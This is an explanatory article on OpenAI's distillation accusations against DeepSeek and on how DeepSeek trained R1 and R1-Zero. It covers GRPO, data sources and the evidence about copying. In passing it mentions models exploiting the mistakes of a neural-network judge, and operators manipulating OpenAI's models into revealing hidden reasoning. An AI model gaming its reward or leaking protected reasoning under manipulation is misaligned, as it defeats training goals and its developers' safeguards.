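# OpenAI's distillation accusations against DeepSeek and the debate over R1's originality

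## What did OpenAI and David Sacks accuse DeepSeek of?

In January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters it suspected that a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same accusation on television in stronger words. Both spoke about a week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that DeepSeek said performed as well as OpenAI's best. Neither published any evidence. The dispute since then has been about both what DeepSeek took from OpenAI and how much of R1 was DeepSeek's own work.

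### The companies and their models

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It released V3, a general chat model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it built on the same base model. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

OpenAI had made this kind of model famous four months earlier. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI released an early version that day and the full version in December. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of o1's working, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

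DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 with the line "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". It gave the model away under a permissive licence and invited other developers to train their own models on R1's outputs.

Investors had priced AI companies and chipmakers on the assumption that leading models need enormous spending on chips. But DeepSeek's model appeared to match o1, and the company reported a training cost of $5.6 million. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, fell 17%, erasing $593 billion of market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

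The famous $5.6 million cost figure was for V3, not R1, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that produced R1 at $294,000.

### Distillation and some other terms

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the research literature, the student is normally the smaller of the two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a lightweight network that learns under the supervision of a more complex one. DeepSeek's accusers used the word more loosely, since V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is not lightweight. OpenAI was concerned with whose outputs the student had learned from.

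Suppose a developer wants to make the student model better at word problems. The developer gives the teacher the question "If three pens cost $2, what do twelve cost?" The teacher generates the reply "Twelve pens make four groups of three, and four times $2 is $8." The developer saves the question and reply as a pair, does the same with a hundred thousand other questions, and trains the student on the pairs. Each training step changes the student's parameters slightly, making the teacher's wording a more probable response to the question. If the training works, the student learns the method of splitting a quantity into groups as well as the answer $8, and it can apply the method to questions the teacher was never given.

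Distillation does not require the teacher model's code or parameters. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Hill (*OpenAI investigating whether DeepSeek improperly obtained data*) that distillation does not expose a model's inner workings, and told Spectrum News (2025) that it is not a security breach. So people who spoke of theft mostly meant that DeepSeek had obtained text that OpenAI sells and used it in a way OpenAI forbids.

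OpenAI permits some distillation and sells a tool for it. On 1 October 2024, OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* announced a service that stores the answers of a strong model such as GPT-4o or o1-preview and uses them to train the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The model being trained is one of OpenAI's own and stays on its platform. But OpenAI's *Business Terms* bar customers, with narrow exceptions, from using outputs to develop models that compete with the company's products.

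Four more terms come up constantly in arguments about R1.

- A base model is a model whose only training so far is in predicting text. R1's is DeepSeek-V3-Base.
- Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model imitates example answers. Distillation usually takes this form, with the teacher's answers as the examples.
- In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers of its own, and the training adjusts it toward those that earn a reward. For a mathematics problem the reward can be as simple as a check that the final number is right.
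- A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's outputs. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), attributes R1's reasoning ability chiefly to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards and has no teacher's solutions to imitate. This difference between imitation and reward makes R1's originality a real question.

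### What each party said on 28 and 29 January

Sacks was the first to speak on the record. On Tuesday 28 January, he told the Fox News programme *The Story* that R1 was "basically comparable" to o1 and estimated the American lead at three to six months. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reports that when asked whether DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property, he said it was "possible". He then explained that in distillation, student models send millions of questions to a parent model and can "essentially mimic the reasoning process they learn from the parent model", according to the transcript in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", but did not describe that evidence.

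In its first response, OpenAI told Fox News that Chinese companies "and others" were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies", but it did not name DeepSeek.

Bloomberg published its own story the same Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) remains the most concrete account from those two days. Its unnamed sources said security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed in the fall of 2024 that people they "believe may be linked to DeepSeek" were withdrawing a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets developers query OpenAI's models from their own software. Microsoft told OpenAI. The sources said the activity could breach OpenAI's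 terms, or could mean the group had tried to get around limits on how much data a customer may take.

On Wednesday 29 January the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek. Most later coverage repeated the phrase "some evidence", but this is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the story quotes only the word "distillation" directly. The text of the story in Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025) also cites a person with direct knowledge, who said that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated API accounts they believed were DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation. Another person, close to OpenAI, said the problem was using the technique "to create your own model for your own purposes".

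OpenAI also issued a new written statement that Wednesday, this time naming DeepSeek. A spokesperson told Axios that the company was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would "share information as we know more" (*OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quoted the same words, but its headline omitted the "may".

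### How strong the statements were, and what stayed private

Only Sacks treated the distillation as an established fact. Even he called theft only "possible", which is not necessarily inconsistent, since a company can distil a model without breaking intellectual property law. OpenAI claimed less than Sacks did, although it runs the API and is best placed to know what its customers asked for. In its written statement, it said only that it was "reviewing" "indications" that DeepSeek "may" have distilled its models. The Microsoft observation is more specific about what was done but leaves doubt about who did it, because "believe may be linked" is a doubly hedged description of the connection between the people involved and DeepSeek.

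Some headlines left all of this out. TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally* also claimed that OpenAI had the evidence to prove it.

Nobody outside could check. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) observed that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence. OpenAI declined to give the Financial Times any details, and Microsoft declined to comment at all. DeepSeek did not answer reporters' questions, which arrived as China's Lunar New Year holiday began. The public therefore did not learn:

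- how many accounts were involved, or what tied them to DeepSeek
- which OpenAI models they had queried, and with what questions
- how much text they took, and over which weeks
- whether any of that text ended up in a training set

The second gap matters most for R1. An early version of o1 was available to some API customers from mid-September 2024, and V3 came out in December, so data withdrawn "in the fall" could have been used to train V3, R1, both or neither. Without knowing whether the accounts were querying GPT-4o or o1, a reader cannot tell which of DeepSeek's products the observation concerns.

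Only DeepSeek knew what went into its models, so OpenAI could not have settled everything by releasing its records of what left its own servers. Nolan (2025) made this point in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. In *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models to train AI*, Chadwick quotes Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, who said that distillation "could be one explanation" of the model's quality, "but not the only one", and that an outsider could not be sure either way.

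### Four separate claims

Reporters disagreed about which model OpenAI was complaining about. Data Center Dynamics understood it to be V3, while TechRadar, working from the same Financial Times story, understood it to be R1. Much of the later argument is similarly confused, using evidence for one charge to support another, so it helps to separate four claims.

1. Accounts linked to DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms. The Microsoft observation and the blocked accounts bear on this claim directly. To establish it, OpenAI would need its account records and a reliable link between the account holders and the company. Heavy use of the API is not enough, since DeepSeek's papers compare its models with OpenAI's, and anyone making such comparisons has a reason to run OpenAI's models on a great many test questions. Nor would a proven breach show what DeepSeek did with the data afterwards.

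2. DeepSeek trained its general chat model, V3, on OpenAI outputs. Rumours to this effect had circulated since V3's release in December, according to Nolan, and users noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot tended to introduce itself as ChatGPT. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told AP News that the likeliest reason was training data "harvested from millions of chat interactions with ChatGPT". The practice would not have been unusual. OpenAI pays people to teach its models what a good answer sounds like, and a company that trains on the resulting answers gets "this human feedback step for free", as the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta put it to the Financial Times. That benefit has more to do with how a chatbot talks than with how well it solves a hard problem.

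3. DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from o1. This is the most damaging of the four to R1's claim to originality. Sacks implied it when he spoke of mimicking a reasoning process, but OpenAI's statements refer only to "our models" and never mention o1. There is an obvious obstacle, which is that OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought. Nolan argues that the step-by-step character of o1's visible answers could still have been enough to help train a rival. OpenAI's own description of o1 lends this some support, since the company said it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the hidden reasoning in its answer.

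4. OpenAI-generated text entered DeepSeek's training data through the web. People post ChatGPT's answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites, and a developer that collects web pages in bulk will collect those answers too. The usual name for this is web contamination. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI alleged it, and it requires no OpenAI account and no intention to copy. It can nonetheless leave a model with the same habit of calling itself ChatGPT that Allen took as a sign of deliberate harvesting. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so the habit alone cannot tell an outsider which of the two happened.

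## How was R1 trained, and where could OpenAI's outputs have entered?

DeepSeek has never published R1's training data, but it has described the training in detail. It first did so in the preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, released with the model in January 2025. Nature published a revised version that September, and its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has the most information about the data. All of this is DeepSeek's own account, but it lets a reader consider at each stage of training whose text the model was learning from.

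DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero was an experiment in reinforcement learning with no example answers. R1, which DeepSeek offered to the public as the equal of OpenAI's o1, was trained in four stages. DeepSeek says the first stage used solutions that R1-Zero had written.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions whose answers a computer can check. The Nature supplement lists about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in the sciences and 15,000 in logic, along with some bug-fixing tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

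1. The model received the question with a short instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second. The instruction did not recommend any way of solving problems.
2. The model wrote 16 answers. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differed.
3. A program scored each answer. One reward was for accuracy: in mathematics, 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. The other was for format, meaning that the reasoning stood between the required markers. The two rewards had equal weight.
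4. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared the 16 scores. It then adjusted the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

The comparison in step 4 gives each answer a number known as its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *G* is the number of answers in the group, which is 16. The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread.

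Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 are well formatted. The format reward is then the same for every answer and cancels out, which leaves 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything in the four right answers, including the reasoning that led to them, so the model can learn a method that nobody showed it.

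In full, GRPO changes the model's parameters so as to maximize this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

- *q* is the question and *o*ᵢ is answer number *i*.
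- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the probability that a model with those parameters writes *o*ᵢ in reply to *q*.
- π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the 16 answers. The ratio ρᵢ is therefore above 1 if the update has made an answer more probable, and below 1 if it has made it less probable.
- The clip function holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a limit that DeepSeek sets. Together with the minimum, it removes the benefit of pushing an answer's probability beyond the limit in one update.
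- D_KL measures how far the model has moved from π_ref, an earlier copy of itself that DeepSeek replaces from time to time. The constant β sets how heavily that movement counts against the update.
- 𝔼 means the average over questions and over the answers the model samples.

The model being trained writes all 16 answers, and π_old and π_ref are earlier versions of the same model, so no teacher's text enters this calculation. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Only the questions and the means of checking the answers come from outside. DeepSeek does not give the origin of every reference answer, and an OpenAI model could in principle have supplied some. But a reference answer in mathematics is a number or a formula, with no working for a student model to imitate.

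GRPO needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. If one is right, that answer's advantage is about +3.87. So reinforcement learning amplifies solutions that the base model can already sometimes produce because of the text it was trained on. According to the supplement, the mathematics and code in that text enable the model to write "plausible solution candidates". OpenAI's outputs could have influenced R1-Zero through that text. DeepSeek concedes that some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models, and it later tried the method on an older base model.

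The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The January 2025 preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%, which is why both numbers circulate. The current version also reports a jump in accuracy at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. The training after that point may explain the higher figure.

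The model's answers grew longer throughout training. According to the supplement, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not rewarded the model for writing them.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 to write more clearly while reasoning roughly as well. The table gives the AIME 2024 score that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for each checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

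| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | – | text prediction only | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base | fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 | first reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base | fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3 | second reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

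As described, the cold-start data, a few thousand worked examples, leaves the most room for outside text to have entered R1's reasoning. According to the supplement, DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote reasoning from R1-Zero in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then used those rewrites as examples to prompt "an LLM", which it does not name, to rewrite more reasoning in the same style, and people checked the results. It also had DeepSeek-V3 tidy the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question.

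The January preprint was vaguer. Among the approaches DeepSeek had "explored", it listed prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, without naming the models. If one of them was OpenAI's, OpenAI's solutions could have gone straight into the training set. Neither account rules out an OpenAI model, but the later one leaves less room for its influence, since the unnamed rewriter would have contributed wording to solutions that R1-Zero had already found.

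DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model at this stage, not R1-Zero, so the cold-start examples raised the score from 15.6% to 59.0%. A few thousand good examples evidently helped a great deal, so it matters who wrote them. But R1-Zero reached 77.9% without seeing any of them, so they cannot explain its score, even if every one secretly came from o1. Most likely, reinforcement learning produced the ability and the examples passed part of it on.

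The first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. It worked like R1-Zero's training, but added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek kept this reward even though it slightly reduced performance. The model again learned from its own answers, so this stage added no new way for a teacher model's text to enter the training.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set. This is distillation in the ordinary sense, with DeepSeek's own model as the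 main teacher.

Some of those 200,000 examples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as a set of 1.5 million examples. An older DeepSeek chat model, V2.5, wrote the answers that did not involve reasoning, and people checked them. For the reasoning questions, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 together with an "original response" to each problem, but the report does not say who or what wrote those responses.

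DeepSeek reused only non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning data for R1. But it had trained V3 on all of that data, and it then used V3 to help prepare R1's data. Any OpenAI text in V3's fine-tuning data could therefore have reached R1 directly, in the reused examples, or indirectly, through V3's rewriting. The direct route would be more likely to affect R1's tone or its descriptions of itself than its mathematics.

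In the last stage, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks for reasoning questions. For questions with no single right answer, it added reward models, which are networks that score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek trained them on ranked responses that the supplement describes only as "generated by models". An OpenAI model could have written some of those responses, but R1 received only scores from the reward models, not text, and this stage added less than two points to its AIME score.

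R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The later stages did more for programming. On Codeforces, a programming-contest site, R1-Zero was rated 1,444 and R1 was rated 2,029. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence about where R1's mathematical reasoning came from, but weaker evidence about its programming.

DeepSeek reported that R1's training cost $294,000, a figure that assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, according to the supplement. R1-Zero, which had no example answers to learn from, accounts for $202,000, more than two-thirds of the total. Creating the fine-tuning data accounts for $10,000 and R1 itself for $82,000. The total excludes the cost of V3 and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

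### What o1's hidden reasoning rules out

To mimic o1's reasoning directly, DeepSeek would have needed its chains of thought, which OpenAI hid. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid them mainly to keep the reasoning free of training pressure, so that researchers could monitor it, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

Hiding the chains blocked the simplest form of copying, which is to train on o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek could still have learned from o1's visible answers, as Nolan suggested, or used them to check its own models' work. OpenAI had also published chains of thought for several sample problems when it announced o1. These were far too few to train on, but one is enough to use in a prompt. The R1 preprint mentions prompting with "a long CoT as an example" without identifying the source of that example. Hidden reasoning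 can sometimes be extracted, too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning.

OpenAI's ordinary chat models displayed any working they produced, so DeepSeek could have copied it at scale. But it would have been a poor source for competition mathematics. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, fewer than V3-Base solved before any reinforcement learning.

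DeepSeek acknowledges in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that it tested rivals' closed models, including GPT-4o, through their APIs. The R1 preprint instead quotes OpenAI's published scores for the December version of o1, explaining that access to that model's API was "challenging in mainland China". This is consistent with DeepSeek having less access to o1 than to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek could use the preview version that OpenAI had released in September.

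### Who had the ideas first

R1 could be free of OpenAI's text and still be unoriginal, if OpenAI had the ideas first. The order of events is fairly clear.

- In mid-2023 an internal OpenAI project gave the first results that convinced the company it could scale up reasoning models, according to Pachocki. OpenAI did not publish them at the time.
- In February 2024 DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).
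- In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1.
- On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released R1-Lite, ten weeks after o1 and two months before R1.

GRPO was therefore public before o1, so DeepSeek cannot have taken it from o1's outputs. But the algorithm alone did not produce a reasoning model. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek applied it to a small model already fine-tuned on 776,000 worked examples. The model generated 64 answers to each question, and a learned reward model scored them. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but far smaller than R1-Zero's. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which left no room for long reasoning. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek later used to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

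GRPO mainly reduced the computing resources needed for training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer will turn out, while GRPO uses the average reward for a group of answers. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, the older algorithm performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning.

OpenAI was the first to show publicly that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought works. Its announcement of o1 reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the data. A competitor could learn from the announcement that the approach was worth a large investment, but would still have had to work out how to do it.

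DeepSeek's paper is consistent with this. In it, DeepSeek credits o1 with being first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and reports that it tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through possible steps, both without success. It makes a narrower claim for its own work, that it is the "first open research to validate" that reasoning can come from reinforcement learning alone. An engineer quoted by Scientific American said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works without OpenAI's examples.

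In late January 2025, the same week OpenAI accused DeepSeek, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, publicly congratulated DeepSeek on "producing an o1-level reasoning model". He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. OpenAI had a strong reason to dispute R1's originality, which makes Chen's acknowledgment more credible. His statement is hard to reconcile with the charge that R1's reasoning was simply copied from o1. But Chen was judging the ideas in the paper, and DeepSeek could have developed its training method independently and still trained on OpenAI's outputs.

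## What does the evidence show about whether R1 copied OpenAI?

Only DeepSeek has seen all of R1's training data, so the evidence about copying is indirect. It comes from DeepSeek's answers to a scientific journal, experiments with the company's training method, quirks in its models' output, and later disclosures by its accusers. The experiments suggest that DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning to build R1, but the evidence cannot rule out that DeepSeek used some OpenAI text.

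### What DeepSeek told Nature

Nature published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025 after peer review. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek, in exchanges with the referees, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

This denial addresses the charge that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from o1. It doesn't cover other uses of OpenAI's outputs, such as training V3 to converse, or whether accounts linked to DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms.

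In the Nature supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and added no synthetic data (text generated by a model). But it had noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and it accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of this training, when developers often use their best data.

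*DeepSeek-R1* gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before OpenAI announced o1. If that is right, web pages could have contaminated the training data with answers from GPT-4o and its predecessors, but not from o1. The cutoff does not apply to the examples DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning. DeepSeek says the mathematics questions in those examples came from competitions held before 2023, but a model could have written the solutions at any time.

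The referees could judge whether this account was plausible, but they could not audit it. The Nature paper includes only samples of the data. An AI governance researcher complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (Springer Nature Communities) that DeepSeek gives detailed counts of its mathematics problems but does not disclose where they came from or how it collected them.

Two specialists found the denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", though that is a modest standard because companies rarely publish their data. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not completely rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.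 He based this on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, but Scientific American does not give their scores. The figures below all come from DeepSeek.

### A test on a model older than o1

V3-Base may have absorbed OpenAI's answers from the web, and reinforcement learning may have worked only because of them. To test this, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that could not have seen o1's reasoning because the Chinese company Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. DeepSeek trained the model for about 10,000 steps.

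| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, ordinary instruction-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The trained model's score of 22.3% is about three correct answers on a 15-question AIME paper, compared with about one for the ordinary version. The trained model also beat GPT-4o, the strongest general chat model OpenAI offered before o1. This is good evidence that the method can improve mathematical reasoning without help from o1.

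But a working method does not show what data DeepSeek used for R1. The test also does not rule out a contribution from older OpenAI models, because Alibaba's training data could have contained ChatGPT's answers too. And 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, though R1-Zero started from a much larger model.

R1-Zero's training record provides some further evidence that DeepSeek didn't secretly start by fine-tuning the model on long, self-correcting solutions from o1. The model's overall use of reflective words rose gradually, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. If the model had been trained on o1's solutions first, it would probably have had that habit from the beginning. Outsiders can download and test the finished model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's account of how it changed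 during training.

A separate concern is that R1 had memorized answers to its test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts that overlapped with test material, but its filter only matched strings of ten words or symbols and could miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, close to o1's 12.0 and far above V3's 3.3. Memorized answers cannot explain that result, but distillation still could, because a student model can learn general methods from its teacher.

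### How much came from the base model?

Critics can accept that reinforcement learning worked and still ask where R1's ability came from. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the R1 paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method works only if the base model is already a decent guesser.

A short calculation shows how strongly the method depends on the starting model. If the model has probability *p* of solving a question on each try, the chance that at least one of its 16 answers is right is

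$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance that a group of answers includes a right one is 56%. That chance falls to 15% for a question it solves 1% of the time, and to less than 2% at 0.1%. The model learns nothing from a group with no right answer, so training makes most progress on questions that the base model can already solve occasionally. It may have little effect on the rest until the model's general skill improves.

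On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model more reliable at what it can already do. If so, R1's originality depends more on its base model's training data, which included answers from OpenAI's models, than DeepSeek's emphasis on rewards suggests.

DeepSeek's own findings partly support the objection. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning unlocks the "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" that base models "inherently possess". The company first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains.

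Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has only 7 billion parameters, improved a great deal, most likely because Alibaba had specialized it for mathematics. If so, a base model's training data can matter as much as its size, as the critics argue.

But the objection does not show that DeepSeek copied o1. V3-Base learned from everything in its training data, including human-written mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says none of that data came from o1. At most, R1 benefited from text by OpenAI's earlier models that was on the web pages used to train V3-Base. Those models were weaker than V3-Base at competition mathematics. GPT-4o scored only 13.4% on AIME 2024, even when DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

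Text generated by OpenAI's models may still have helped V3-Base learn to solve easier mathematics problems or to explain its steps. To measure that contribution, DeepSeek would have to remove the text, retrain the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning. That would be expensive, and the filtering would be imperfect because AI-generated answers on the web are often unlabeled.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

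DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly, in an experiment its accusers could reasonably cite. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores in percent. MATH-500 tests competition math, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

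| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, and that small models trained by reinforcement learning may not catch up even with enormous computing power. A developer with access to a strong model's reasoning would therefore have had a powerful incentive to copy it.

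The experiment shows why a company might want to distil o1, but not that DeepSeek had to. The distilled model learned from complete chains of thought, which DeepSeek could generate with its own models, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. Reinforcement learning can also achieve more than 47.0%. When DeepSeek applied it to the much larger V3-Base, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9%, which is higher than the distilled model's score.

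### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Users began reporting that DeepSeek's chatbot identified itself as ChatGPT when it ran on V3, before R1 came out. These reports are relevant to whether DeepSeek trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but have little to do with how R1 learned mathematics.

Web contamination could explain the habit without deliberate copying, because a language model answers questions about its identity with whatever its training makes most probable. DeepSeek has admitted that its web data contained many OpenAI answers, which makes this explanation more plausible.

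But fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations could produce the same behavior. DeepSeek has not said who or what wrote some of the answers it used to fine-tune V3, so it remains possible that it deliberately distilled ChatGPT into V3.

Similarities of style are harder still to interpret. If R1 phrases or formats its answers as ChatGPT does, it could have learned to do so from OpenAI's outputs, from web pages that contain them, or from human raters with similar tastes. Popular chatbot tests may also push models toward the same style. DeepSeek evaluated R1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which an OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges which of two answers is better. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests may end up with the style GPT-4 Turbo rates highly, without training on any of its text. Even a close match in style would be weak evidence about where R1's mathematical ability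 came from, since R1-Zero learned mathematics from rewards for correct final answers.

### What accusers have disclosed since

In a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. The accusation mostly concerns the first of the original charges, that people linked to DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI apparently tied those people to DeepSeek more firmly than the sources who described Microsoft's observation a year earlier. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, it told the committee that DeepSeek employees were involved in collecting OpenAI's outputs.

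Even so, the memo adds little about R1 itself. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the next generation of R1, meaning a successor to the model released in January 2025.

In their Reuters story about the memo, Seetharaman and Arámburo describe distillation as having an older, stronger model evaluate a newer model's answers. Such evaluation is different from training the newer model on the stronger model's answers, and it would not explain R1-Zero, whose rewards came from automatic checks.

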